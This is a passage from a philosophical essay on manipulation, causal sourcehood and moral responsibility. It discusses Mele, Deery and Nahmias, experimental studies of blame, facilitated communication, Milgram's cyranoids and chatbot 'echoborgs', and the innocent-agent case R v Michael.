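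Mele holds Chuck responsible for his murders but can't see Beth as responsible for hers. He doesn't deny that she acts. She kills George intentionally, and would presumably have waited for him to come back if he had gone out for the day. But the values behind the plan seem foreign to her.

Mele changes the story to find out what excuses Beth. In one variant, there is a tiny chance that the new values will not fully take hold, or that she will break down before acting on them. Her action is then no longer determined, but she seems no more responsible. Mele also thinks we would judge her the same way if the change had been caused not by psychologists but by a brain tumour or a strange electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle. So neither determinism nor anyone's intention seems to explain why we excuse her.

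A better explanation is that Beth had worked for her character, and it was removed without giving her a say. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of views on which such people are excused because the change bypassed their capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their own values. An ordinary change of heart, even a dramatic one, may use those capacities, but Beth was asleep when her values changed and couldn't use them.

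Frankfurt would reply that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, so Beth is in the same position as everyone else. Mele answers that this is only partly true, because Beth had some control over how she became kind but none over how she became murderous. Internalists can accept this difference and still hold her responsible for the killing. De Marco and Cyr describe McKenna's suggestion that someone like Beth is as responsible for what she does as Chuck is, but that Chuck is responsible for more things, because he is also to blame for his character. This view is consistent, but it means fully blaming Beth for a murder she would have found unthinkable the day before.

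### Making a mechanism one's own

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, turns his verdict about Beth into a condition. Roughly, a person isn't responsible for an act if recent manipulation without his consent replaced some of his values with ones that made the act attractive, and left him either unable to bring himself to do otherwise or able to only because of other values it gave him. The replaced values must be ones he had long held and was responsible for having, and they must have ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Mele calls this a negative condition because it requires only that a person's past doesn't contain something.

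Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person's responsibility depends partly on his past. To be responsible, he must act from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is his own. He makes it his own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, he must see that his choices affect the world and that others can fairly resent or thank him for what he does, and he must have come to these beliefs in an appropriate way from his own evidence.

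Ernie seems to meet this requirement. As a boy he might have broken a window with a ball and had to apologise. Children learn from such experiences that they make things happen and have to answer for them. Diana foresaw that Ernie would learn this, but he still learned it from his own experience. On the morning after the operation, Beth has had no comparable chance to take responsibility for a way of thinking based on Chuck's values.

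Mele doubts that this past is necessary. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and who can shed any of her values at will. If she is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, despite having no past. Mele also describes Phil, a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves resentment or gratitude. One night, surgeons give him the opposite belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that he isn't responsible for this, because he didn't acquire his new belief from his own experience. That is hard to accept, since his kindness hasn't changed.

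Phil is a serious problem for the third part of their requirement. Athena is a smaller problem, because few people have firm opinions about someone who is one second old. The disagreement matters little for Ernie because he passes both tests.

### Nothing to overwrite

Ernie passes Mele's test because Diana does her work when he is only a zygote. A zygote is a single cell with no values to erase and no capacity to assess new ones, so she doesn't bypass any judgment of his. She doesn't displace an earlier Ernie either, because without her those atoms would not have formed that zygote and he would not have existed. Even if she had only altered an existing zygote, she would have changed what sort of person it became without taking anything away from someone whose character had already formed.

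This is why De Marco and Cyr say that theories about bypassing can't distinguish Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. Once his capacities develop, nobody bypasses them. A compatibilist can therefore excuse Beth and still hold Ernie responsible, and Mele argues that this is consistent.

Timing would matter if Diana waited. Mele imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is only just old enough to be responsible for anything. If manipulators gave him a nasty child's values overnight and he hurt a playmate the next day, it would seem unfair to blame him. He has no long-standing character like Beth's, but he has already learned from what he does and changed some of his behaviour. So a child can have something to overwrite before he is fully responsible, although a zygote has nothing.

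Ernie seems to have the least to complain about, even though Diana's planning is the most complete. Beth loses her own character for a day, while Diana chooses Ernie's for life, but nobody chooses the character he starts with. Mickelson uses this to suggest a different reason why Ernie might lack free will, which is that he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires. That failure doesn't depend on deterministic laws, so if it makes Ernie unfree, it also makes Bernie unfree, along with people in universes where determinism is false. Diana's plan would then illustrate a limit that applies to everyone.

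Athena's origin raises a more basic doubt than Ernie's. Davidson held that a being who sprang into existence fully formed would at first have no thoughts, because thoughts get their content partly from past dealings with the world. If he was right, Athena can't yet act, whether a goddess made her or lightning did. Ernie doesn't have this problem, because he has known his sister for years by the time he considers the loan.

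## Causal tests of where an action comes from

Waller argued that Diana's intention weakens Ernie's responsibility because it is effective, but it was unclear why effectiveness should matter. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offered an explanation in 2017. They hold that the source of an action is whatever the action follows most dependably when circumstances change. That is usually the person's own decision, but Deery and Nahmias think that in Ernie's case it is the decision of Diana, the goddess who designed him to act as he did.

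### Interventions and invariance

Deery and Nahmias start from interventionism, a theory of causation developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down with a finger doesn't bring on a storm, so the barometer doesn't cause storms. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which sets one variable and leaves the rest of the system as it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, interventions have no essential connection with human action, so the needle could just as well be pushed by a falling book.

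A causal link is invariant to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere. Striking a match lights it in a kitchen or a cellar, but not in a downpour. Deery and Nahmias compare links in two respects, which Tierney and Glick (2020), in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call reliability and stability. Suppose X and W are both causes of Y. The link from X is stronger than the link from W if and only if it is stronger in both respects:

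1. Reliability: with the background held fixed, the link from X correctly predicts Y for a wider range of settings of X than the link from W does for settings of W.
2. Stability: the link from X goes on predicting Y correctly through a wider range of relevant changes in the background than the link from W does.

The causal source of Y is the cause with the strongest link to it. Two causes can tie, and then both are sources.

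### Danny and Manny

Deery and Nahmias apply this test to a pair of stories by Mele. In a deterministic universe, Danny finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID. He considers returning it, but decides to keep the money and does. Manny lives exactly the same life, but Diana assembled his zygote thirty years earlier so that he would decide to keep the money.

If Danny's deliberation had ended differently, he would not have kept the money, so his decision is a cause of the theft. The link is also fairly stable. He would have kept the money whatever the weather or the color of the wallet, though perhaps not if a police officer had suddenly appeared. The same is true of Manny, but Diana's decision has a more stable link to Manny's theft than his own decision does. She would have foreseen an officer's appearance and adjusted her plan. Deery and Nahmias conclude that Danny is the source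 of his theft and that Diana is the source of Manny's.

They also claim that a person is free and responsible in doing something only if its causal source lies in his "compatibilist agential structure", the psychological features that compatibilists usually think are enough for free will. Manny has these features, but on their view the theft doesn't have its source there.

Earlier events guarantee Danny's theft too, because his universe is deterministic. But it would be hard to find one linked to the theft as stably as his decision is. Suppose a power cut sent his parents to bed early one night in 1986, which led to Danny's birth and eventually to the theft. The power cut would not have led to the theft if his mother had had a cold, or if the owner of the wallet had walked home by another street. So Danny is still the source of what he does under determinism, and the no-difference premise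 of the manipulation argument is false. In McKenna's terms, this is a soft-line reply.

The test also rules out Black as the source of Jones's decision. Black only waits while Jones makes up his mind, so he isn't a cause of the decision.

### The milk again, with invented numbers

We can illustrate the test by applying it to the man with the device and the woman he sends out for milk, using invented numbers.

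Suppose there are 100 evenings that differ in the weather, the traffic and who telephones. C is the controller's setting, either "milk" or "no milk". R is the woman's reasons at six o'clock, which favour either going out or staying in. A is her coming home with milk. C and R have two settings each, so neither is more reliable than the other and the result depends on stability. We can measure the stability of each link by counting the evenings on which A happens with one setting but not the other.

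First we set R ourselves, so that the controller has no influence on it. When we set R so that her reasons favour going, she buys milk on 80 evenings out of 100. On 19 evenings something puts her off, such as a storm or a long call from her sister, and on one the shop is shut. When we set R so that her reasons favour staying in, she never buys any. The link from R to A therefore holds on 80 of the 100 evenings.

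Now suppose the controller corrects every deviation. With C at "milk", he sends her on through the storm and makes her cut the call short, so she buys milk on 99 evenings. With C at "no milk", he keeps her at home. His link holds on 99 evenings, so he is the source. Her link still scores 80 because, as Tierney and Glick explain, we have to ignore the controller when we assess it. If we let him keep intervening with C at "milk", changing her reasons would make no difference, because he would change them back.

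A second controller acts only once, at six o'clock, when he plants her reasons for going and then leaves. His device fails on one evening in twenty, whatever else is happening, so she buys milk on 76 of 80 evenings. The link between her reasons and buying milk holds on 80, so she is the source. A controller who works only through her reasons, and always plants the same ones at the same time, can at best tie with her, because on any evening when his setting decides whether she buys milk, her reasons decide it too.

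A third controller also acts only once, but he knows how the whole evening will go and chooses when to act. He plants the wish before the storm breaks or after her sister hangs up, and never when the device would fail. She buys milk on 99 evenings, so he is the source, even though he never corrects her.

| Controller | Evenings on which A depends on C | Evenings on which A depends on R | Causal source |
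|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every deviation | 99 | 80 without him, 0 with him at work | The controller |
| Acts once, without foresight | 76 | 80 | The woman |
| Acts once, with complete foresight | 99 | 80 | The controller |

The first two verdicts agree with the control condition, but the third is more surprising. On a calm evening when the device is working, the second and third controllers both press the button at six, plant the same wish and go home. In both cases, she walks to the shop in the same way and would turn back for the same reasons. Yet she is the source in only one case, because of what the third controller would have done in worse weather.

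Diana is like the third man. The psychologist Marius Usher objected in 2018 that she can't ensure the theft, because it happens thirty years after she finishes her work and she could do nothing about rain that day. Tierney and Glick answer that we should imagine a world in which it was going to rain and ask whether her decision would still have led to the theft. It would, because she would have planned for the rain. This seems the right way to apply the test, but it makes Manny's status depend on plans that Diana never had to make.

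Manny still acts, and Deery and Nahmias don't deny it. On their theory, his decision causes the theft. The condition they add is for freedom and responsibility, and a person could fail to meet it while guiding every step of what he does.

The test helps explain why a controller's intention seems important. Someone with a goal changes his methods when circumstances change, so the result still follows his decision. A discharge in the brain doesn't adapt like this, but the disease that kept restoring the woman's wish would also have a very stable link to her behaviour. If stability is what matters, intention matters only because it usually makes the link between decision and result stable.

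Deery and Nahmias accept that Manny may be responsible if Diana can't ensure the theft, since her link to it would be weaker. Tierney and Glick point out that defenders of manipulation arguments readily replace the manipulator with something like Pereboom's accidental machine. Anyone who thinks Manny would still not be responsible in that case will find the test unconvincing.

### The boss and the assassin

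Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different people. For example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the man's dinner on a Thursday evening, and does.

The assassin's decision seems more reliably linked to the murder. She can choose among many methods and times, and each choice predicts the murder, whereas the boss can only choose whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision seems more stably linked to it. An assassin who killed for fun might stay at home if she had a cold. One with orders from the boss would go anyway, and if she failed, he could hire another. Since neither link is stronger in both respects, the test doesn't identify a source.

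Deery and Nahmias could accept that the murder has no causal source, but then neither the boss nor the assassin would be responsible for it, which is absurd. They could instead say that either kind of strength is enough to make someone a source, so that both the boss and the assassin qualify. But Manny's decision is as reliably linked to his theft as Diana's is, so he would also be a source, and their reply to the manipulation argument would fail.

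Prioritizing reliability would make the assassin the only source and excuse the boss merely because he had fewer options. Prioritizing stability would excuse the assassin and also produce strange results in ordinary accidents. Suppose an inattentive driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might have led to a crash in a wider range of conditions than his inattention would, but he is still to blame. Tierney and Glick add a careful lorry driver whose vehicle makes the crash worse. Her driving might have the most stable link to the outcome, though she did nothing wrong.

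Being a source may come in degrees. The boss might then be more of a source than the assassin, but both could be responsible. Tierney and Glick find this plausible, but on this view Manny is as much a source as Danny, because their decisions are equally strongly linked to their actions. Diana may be more of a source than Manny, but that doesn't make him less of one, just as one gang member doesn't become less guilty when another joins.

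Tierney and Glick also consider a reply on behalf of Deery and Nahmias. The assassin knows who hired her, so her decision already includes the boss's orders as a reason. If we count that reason as part of her psychology, her link to the murder is at least as stable as the boss's. But then she comes out ahead in both respects, and the test again fails to pick out the boss. We could arrange the variables to get a more sensible answer, but Tierney and Glick object that we would then be using our views about responsibility to build the model that was supposed to determine who is responsible.

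This is a strong objection to using the causal source to decide who is responsible. The case also shows that we can know who acted without finding the source. The assassin poisoned the dinner, whether or not the boss's decision had the more stable link to the death. Tierney and Glick think the test is better suited to deciding where to intervene. If we want fewer crashes, for example, filling the pothole may work better than lecturing drivers.

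In the later paper *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2022), Deery and Nahmias criticize the manipulation argument on different grounds. They argue that in a world with laws of nature like ours, determinism doesn't imply that perfect prediction is possible. If they are right, perhaps no one in such a world could have Diana's foresight, and a real controller who acted once would be more like the second man than the third. This doesn't help with the boss and the assassin, since neither has to predict anything perfectly.

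### How people judge someone who has been manipulated

Arguments about Plum and Ernie depend heavily on readers' reactions to the two characters. Several psychologists and philosophers have run experiments to find out what causes these reactions. Participants might be responding to the controller's intention, to damage he has done to the other person's mind, or to how firmly he controls what that person does.

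Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, tested the idea that damage is the reason. He had 240 people read about Bill, who carefully considers whether to kill Mrs. White, kills her and fully endorses having done so. A scientist, Dr. Z, hates Mrs. White and plans to raise a child who will want her dead. Half the participants read that Dr. Z had carried out this plan on Bill. The others read that another family had adopted Bill just in time, and that he came to hate Mrs. White purely by chance.

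Thirty-six per cent of those who read that Dr. Z had raised Bill agreed that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false or limited information, and whether the killing conflicted with who he was "deep down inside". He then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through others. He calculated that 82 per cent of the effect of Dr. Z's involvement passed through these judgments about Bill's mind. The remaining effect was not statistically significant.

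In a second study, another 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and had hopes and dreams like anyone else's. This time 66 per cent agreed that he killed her of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people excuse Bill because they think manipulation has impaired him, not because he lacks ultimate control over what he became. Sripada also says that many participants did imagine an undamaged Bill and tended to call him free, in reply to the possible objection that ordinary people can't imagine such cases properly.

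The second study is good evidence that damage matters, because Sripada changed what people knew about Bill's mind and their judgments changed with it. The mediation result is less persuasive because two of the three statements about Bill's deeper self mention Dr. Z, including one that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". People who agree with that statement may be judging that Dr. Z was in control, whether or not they think Bill's mind is damaged.

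In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw looked more directly at intention. In their first study, 78 people read about a government that destroys farm machinery and sets fire to food stores. Hungry industrial workers hear on the news that a neighbouring village has plenty of food. They raid it, steal from the farmers and kill people. In one version the government caused the shortage to bring about such an attack, while in the other it did so by accident. The workers don't know the government's intentions in either version.

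Participants rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 4.35 when the government had planned the attack and 5.32 when it had not. This was a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

In the second study, which had 334 participants, the government always intended an attack on a village called Shaki. Participants blamed the workers slightly less if they raided Shaki (3.89) than if they raided Nobi, a village on the other side of the country (4.27). They blamed the government about equally in both versions. Phillips and Shaw take this to show that blame depends on whether the act matches the intention exactly. But the workers had learned from the news that Shaki had food to spare, which gave them a better reason to go there than to Nobi. Their own reasons may explain some of this small difference in blame.

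Later studies examined how the government's intention affects blame for the workers. The third, with 123 people, suggested that the intention matters partly because it makes people think the government caused the workers' attack. Phillips and Shaw then tested this explanation against the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to share out, so that blaming the government more leaves less for the workers. They ran the comparison with 189 people and then with another 405, using four different stories. Participants' views of how far the manipulator had made the others act helped explain how much they blamed the others, but their views of how badly the manipulator had behaved did not.

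The fifth study, with 300 people, tested whether participants imagined harder circumstances when someone had created them on purpose. They didn't, since they rated the circumstances as an equally strong cause of the act whether someone had created them intentionally or by accident. But they agreed much more that the manipulator had made the others act when the manipulator created the circumstances intentionally (5.27) than by accident (3.51).

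These studies make it hard to believe that damage is the whole explanation. Nobody tampers with the workers' minds, yet people blame them less when someone else has planned what they do. The philosopher Adam Feltz found something similar in 2013. His participants reduced a man's responsibility significantly less if a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than if a person had, according to Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017).

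Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo tried to separate the features that manipulation usually combines. In each of their seven experiments, participants read about a chain of five events in which a first cause affects a second, which then kills a person. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug in it makes him desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table into a man called Cedric, who hits his head and dies. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. In other versions, a dog with no intentions takes the businessman's place.

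Their first experiment used the answers of 480 people, after excluding 144 others for reasons such as failing simple questions about the story. It confirmed that people hold someone less responsible when another person has manipulated him. It compared the tourist with the pigeon, however, and they differ in many ways at once. The other experiments therefore added one feature at a time to the first cause:

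- being a person, though one who acts by accident
- acting intentionally
- foreseeing what will follow
- intending what the second person does
- intending the death itself, and bringing it about by changing the second person's surroundings
- bringing it about by "bypassing" the second person's mind, as the pill does

Several of these features, including intentionally influencing someone else, affected how people judged responsibility, but bypassing reduced it most. Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by arguing that one person's mental states change what the outcome depends on. If the tourist can give the businessman whatever desire the plan requires, the death depends less on what the businessman would otherwise have wanted.

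This explanation fits an earlier study by Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley (2006), which Murray and Lombrozo also describe. In its scenario, hijackers force one hostage to kill another. The more effectively they restrict the first hostage's alternatives, the less responsible participants think he is. The hijackers want the killing in every version, so their intention alone can't explain this. The result suggests people also care how much choice the controller leaves.

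People's judgments therefore seem to depend on damage, the controller's intention, and how firmly he controls the other person. Damage has a large effect when the story suggests it. The controller's intention reduces blame for the person he controls even when that person's mind and circumstances are the same, partly by making the controller look like the cause of what that person does. It is less clear from the experiments whether people track stability in Deery and Nahmias's exact sense. People who agreed that the government "made" the workers attack may have thought that the attack would have happened whatever else changed, or only that the government got what it wanted.

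### What people judge and what is so

Almost all of these questions concern blame, freedom or causation, and most presuppose that the manipulated person acted. Someone who denies that Bill killed Mrs. White "of his own free will" may still be sure that he killed her. Even the statement that the government made the workers attack the village describes the workers as attacking it. Low ratings for freedom or responsibility are therefore no reason to think that people see Bill or the workers as conduits who do nothing themselves.

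An experiment can show that people treat the two versions of Phillips and Shaw's first story differently, but we need an argument to decide whether they should. The workers are equally hungry and hear the same news in both versions. If blame should depend only on what the workers faced and how they responded, participants are wrong to excuse them because of a plot the workers knew nothing about. But participants may have noticed something important if blame should also depend on whether someone was using the workers.

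The practical stakes are clearest in entrapment, where a government agent induces someone to commit a crime. Phillips and Shaw say that legal discussion has focused on what the defendant originally intended and on whether the temptation would have drawn in someone not disposed to crime. They suggest that jurors may also blame a defendant less if the agent created the temptation in order to cause the crime. A court could discourage such tactics without believing that the decision was any less the defendant's own.

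People's judgments matter when an argument relies on them as evidence. If readers excuse Plum because they imagine that the neuroscientists have damaged his mind, their reaction is little evidence about an undamaged man in a deterministic world. Sripada is right that this is a problem for Pereboom. But a third of the participants in Sripada's second study did not agree that Bill killed of his own free will, even though the story described him as much like anyone else. Some of them may have been responding to what Pereboom cares about.

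Compatibilists can't rely on the experiments alone either. Pereboom cites Feltz's work and Murray and Lombrozo's when he discusses the reply that people are responsible only if nobody has intentionally manipulated them. As *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* makes clear, the usual challenge to such views is a case in which a natural force has the same effect as a manipulator. Feltz's participants judged the man with the tumour differently, but to show that they were right, we would have to find a difference in what he could do, or explain why his responsibility should depend on anything else.

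## People who carry out another person's words or acts

Philosophers can stipulate where Plum's and Ernie's thoughts come from because both characters are invented. When a real person passes on someone else's words, we have to find out whose words they are, and that person may be wrong about that.

### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is a technique for people who can't speak, many of whom have autism or cerebral palsy. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the client's hand or arm while the client points at letters or types. Rosemary Crossley, a teacher, first used it in Australia with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, which defends the technique, says that the original aim was for clients to become independent, and that facilitators were to withdraw their physical support as soon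 as they could. People who had never spoken seemed to begin typing sentences and even long reports.

A great deal depended on who was really writing. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* mentions a girl with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disability who apparently typed that she wanted to leave her institution and study at a school, and a court gave her permission. In several American cases, people were accused of sexual abuse in messages that clients had supposedly typed with a facilitator.

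Facilitators learn that they must not influence what the client types. A facilitator who succeeds is a conduit for the client's thoughts, but if the facilitator does influence the typing, the client's hand becomes a conduit for the facilitator's thoughts. Both cases look the same to an onlooker, who sees two hands moving together over a keyboard, and they may feel the same to the facilitator.

A simple test can show whether the client or the facilitator is choosing the words. The experimenter shows them different pictures, hides each from the other person, and asks the client to type the name of his. If he has seen a shoe, she has seen a cup, and the typed word is "cup", the word must have come from her.

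Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues published one of the first American tests of this kind in 1993. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the technique, describes their test of 12 autistic clients and nine facilitators at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York. Nine of the clients reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations with a facilitator's help. The facilitators believed firmly in the technique, and the researchers expected to find at least some evidence that it worked. In some trials only the client saw a picture, and in others the client and facilitator saw the same picture or different ones.

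In 180 trials, the judges found no clear correct response to the client's picture. When the client and facilitator had different pictures, the only correct answers named the facilitator's. Before the study, the clients had all typed their consent with a facilitator, so that consent had probably come from the facilitators. The researchers had also asked parents, guardians or a consent committee for consent.

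Defenders of the technique reply that autistic people often have trouble finding words, especially under pressure. This could explain why a client typed nothing or the wrong word, but not why the word so often matched a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Other researchers have shown clients an object while the facilitator was out of the room, and the clients couldn't describe it when she came back and helped them type.

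Professional bodies have rejected the technique. The American Psychological Association said in 1994 that it had no scientifically demonstrated support. The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, which promotes other ways of communicating without speech, declined to support it in 2014. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association called it discredited and said it should not be used. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi note that successive reviews of the research have found no empirical support for the claim that the texts come from the client.

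Some researchers still dissent. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) reports that facilitated texts generally bear the linguistic marks of both people, and concludes that they write together. But its methods can't show who decided what a particular sentence would say. A client whose hand drifts or resists might affect the length or spelling of words without choosing the message. The picture test is better evidence of who chose the message, because it traces a particular piece of information to the person who had it.

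### How facilitators miss their own part

The facilitators in Wheeler's study were devastated by the results, which suggests that they had not been faking. Novices can make the same mistake. *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* describes an experiment in which forty students learned the technique from a commercial training video and then facilitated for a woman they believed was disabled and unable to speak. She was working with the experimenters. All forty produced messages that they attributed at least partly to her, and most attributed them entirely to her. In 89 per cent of cases the messages matched information that the students had received, most of which the woman didn't know.

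In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow ask why facilitators produce sensible answers when they are trying not to, and why they then credit the answers to someone else. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums in 1904 by tapping its hoof. Hans was responding to his trainer, who leaned forward slightly when he asked a question and straightened up when the horse had tapped enough times. The trainer refused to believe this even after investigators explained it to him. The case is also a reason for caution about clients who type without anyone touching them, since a helper can give cues from a distance.

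To study how the answers arise, Wegner and his colleagues asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students correctly answered 82 per cent of the easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, but only 54 per cent of the hard ones. Passengers waiting for trains in Boston did much the same. In another experiment, offering students a chance to win $50 for the most random answers did not change how often they were correct, though those offered the prize underestimated how often they had been right. People seem to find it hard to keep what they know out of their answers, even when they try.

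The next experiment was closer to real facilitation. Each of 19 students put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a partner rested two fingers on top of them. The student believed that both of them could hear the questions, and had to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was an accomplice whose headphones played no questions. The students still answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly. On average, they estimated the partner's influence on the answers at 36 per cent, and nobody gave the true figure of zero.

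In a further experiment, 66 students first watched a film that either promoted or debunked facilitated communication. Those who saw the promotional film credited the partner with 41 per cent of the influence, compared with 24 per cent among those who saw the debunking film. They were also more inclined to say they had felt a pulse from the partner's finger just before they answered. But the film did not affect how many answers were right. Students' accuracy was also almost unrelated to how much credit they gave the partner, so producing an answer and deciding whose it was seem to be separate processes.

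Wegner and colleagues conclude that people don't know directly that they caused their own actions. They infer it from what they see, what they feel in their muscles, what they were thinking beforehand, and who else could have acted. Psychologists call the resulting feeling the sense of agency, which illness and brain stimulation can also disturb. When two people's hands move together, these clues are poor, and a facilitator who believes in her client relies on that belief to judge who acted.

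The laboratory students, however, were only partly deceived. Thirteen of the 19 thought they had influenced the answers more than their partner had. In the first experiment, students who answered more questions correctly also tended to give higher estimates of how many they had answered correctly. So people in the experiments more often misjudged their share of the work than failed to notice it altogether. The students who learned from the training video were more completely mistaken, perhaps because they thought they were helping someone who had no other way to speak.

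On Davidson's account, facilitators act when they type. A student who presses "no" when the taped question is whether there are 15 months in a year means to press the key that her partner has in mind. She also reports her own knowledge without meaning to, much as the officer who meant to call for tea sank a ship. She also guides her finger to the key and would move it if it landed on the wrong one.

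The answer also begins in her, at least on the nearest-cause reading of the origination condition, because her own knowledge produced it. She sincerely believes she is a conduit but is in fact the source, so feeling like a conduit is not much evidence of being one. Block's chess cheat, by contrast, copies each grandmaster's moves against the other and knows he is a conduit.

The client whose hand the facilitator holds is still an agent, even though he is not the source of the message and, if she is steering his hand, isn't typing either. He can still look away, pull back his hand or push the keyboard off the table. A facilitator who trusts the typed words risks overlooking what he is telling her in these other ways. If he is trying to leave the room while the screen shows a message that he is happy to go on, she should believe that he wants to leave.

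### Words through an earpiece

In speech shadowing, a person repeats someone else's words aloud almost as soon as she hears them. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, report that people can do this in their native language with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds, and can attend to other things at the same time. In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram began using shadowing to let one person talk through another. The speaker wore a hidden earpiece and repeated whatever a distant source told her to say. Milgram called such pairs cyranoids, after Cyrano de Bergerac, the poet in Edmond Rostand's play who gives a handsome but inarticulate rival the words to woo a woman.

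Milgram once supplied the answers for children of 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them. None of the teachers sensed that the children were not speaking for themselves. The teachers saw a child's lips move and heard a child's voice, and had no reason to suspect that someone else was choosing the words.

Corti and Gillespie replaced the human source with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg, a person whose words come from a computer program. A researcher in the next room typed what the listener said into the chatbot, shortening it if necessary, and read the chatbot's replies into a microphone for the speaker to repeat. So two people relayed the chatbot's words, although the listener saw only one. The researchers also wrote a few replies for one of the chatbots, such as "My name is Kim", to keep its identity consistent.

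In the first study, 41 people talked to a chatbot and a person at the same time and had to say which was which. They knew that any speaker in front of them was only repeating words. In the second, 58 people had to decide whether their partner was repeating a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot. The 41 participants in the third study believed they were meeting another volunteer, and nobody mentioned computers until after the researchers had interviewed them about the conversation.

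| | Chatbot's words on a screen | Chatbot's words spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: correctly picked out the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| Study 1: average rating of how human-like the chatbot was, from 1 to 10 | 2.14 | 4.05 |
| Study 2: thought a person was imitating a chatbot | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Study 3: felt they had spoken to a computer or robot | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

People who were comparing the chatbot with a human being could still identify it when a person spoke its words. When they had no such comparison, they were much less likely to suspect a computer if a person was speaking. In the third study, 15 of the 20 participants who met a speaker thought she had been acting or following a script, and some guessed that the study was about how people cope with someone shy or disabled. Those who met a speaker also felt less comfortable than those who read the replies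 on a screen. But they attributed what seemed wrong to the woman herself, and hardly any of them considered that her words might come from a machine.

These were small laboratory studies, and people half expect to meet actors in a laboratory. The studies also used chatbots from 2015, which easily lost track of a conversation and sometimes took several seconds to answer. A modern language model would give listeners fewer clues. Even so, the results illustrate how readily people assume that a speaker composed the words they hear.

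### What the speaker still does

A woman who repeats words from an earpiece is speaking on purpose. She has agreed to take part, she could take out the earpiece, and she corrects herself if she stumbles over a word. Her speaking therefore meets the control condition. But she doesn't choose what to say, and she can't correct what a sentence says without departing from what she agreed to do.

Her power to refuse is also limited, because she speaks only a fraction of a second behind her source and often has to begin a sentence before she knows how it will end. If the source feeds her an insult, she may have said most of it before she understands it. An interpreter who waits for the end of each sentence has more time to object, although he is no more expressing his own opinion than she is.

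A person who speaks words supplied by someone else still contributes something to the conversation. According to *The Body That Speaks*, the source provides the words and grammar, but the speaker provides some of the style and, unless the source tells her otherwise, all of the facial expressions, gestures and posture. A practised speaker will shake her head as she says "no". If she rolled her eyes when repeating a compliment, she might lead the listener to take it as an insult.

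Suppose a voice in a woman's ear says "I'm from London", and she repeats it although she grew up in Leeds. She isn't trying to tell anyone about her childhood. But if she knows that the listener takes the words to be hers, she is knowingly helping to deceive him, and she is responsible for her part in the deception even though someone else chose the words. She can truthfully say that she was only repeating what she heard, but that doesn't explain why she was willing to say it.

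The woman with the planted decision to buy milk is a conduit for that decision but the agent of the walk, which is the only part she managed herself. The speaker is a conduit for the words, since someone else decides what they are, but she is the agent of the repeating because she decides for herself to do it.

It is less clear whether a speaker can be a conduit for a chatbot, which may have no thoughts or decisions for her to pass on. One chatbot, Cleverbot, drew its replies from earlier conversations with people online. Someone repeating those replies aloud may have been passing on pieces of what strangers had typed, without any one person having meant anything by the whole.

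### Innocent agents and R v Michael

Criminal law has long dealt with people who unknowingly carry out another person's plan. If a person commits a crime by using someone who doesn't know the plan, or a child too young to be guilty, the law can treat her as having committed it herself. Lawyers call the person she used an innocent agent.

The 1840 English case R v Michael is a standard but odd example. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son, George. She gave his nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum, a poisonous preparation of opium, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. Stephens thought he didn't need any medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Another child found it and gave some to George, who died. At her trial for murder, Michael argued that the other child had caused his death, but the court held that Michael had caused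 it.

Two modern summaries explain the decision differently. Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867* treats it as a question of causation, and reports that the court found Michael had caused her son's death. LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, which describes Michael's case under another case's name, adds that the law regards an innocent agent's act as the act of the person who set events in motion. The second claim is much stronger, because someone can cause a death through another person's act without that act becoming her own.

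Michael intended to use Stephens to carry out the plan, but Stephens never became a conduit for it. Unlike a staff used to move a stone, she could decide whether the act was needed. She considered the instruction, decided that the boy was well, and didn't follow it. Her judgment stopped the plan as Michael had conceived it, even though nobody had told her about the poison and she wasn't trying to save the boy's life.

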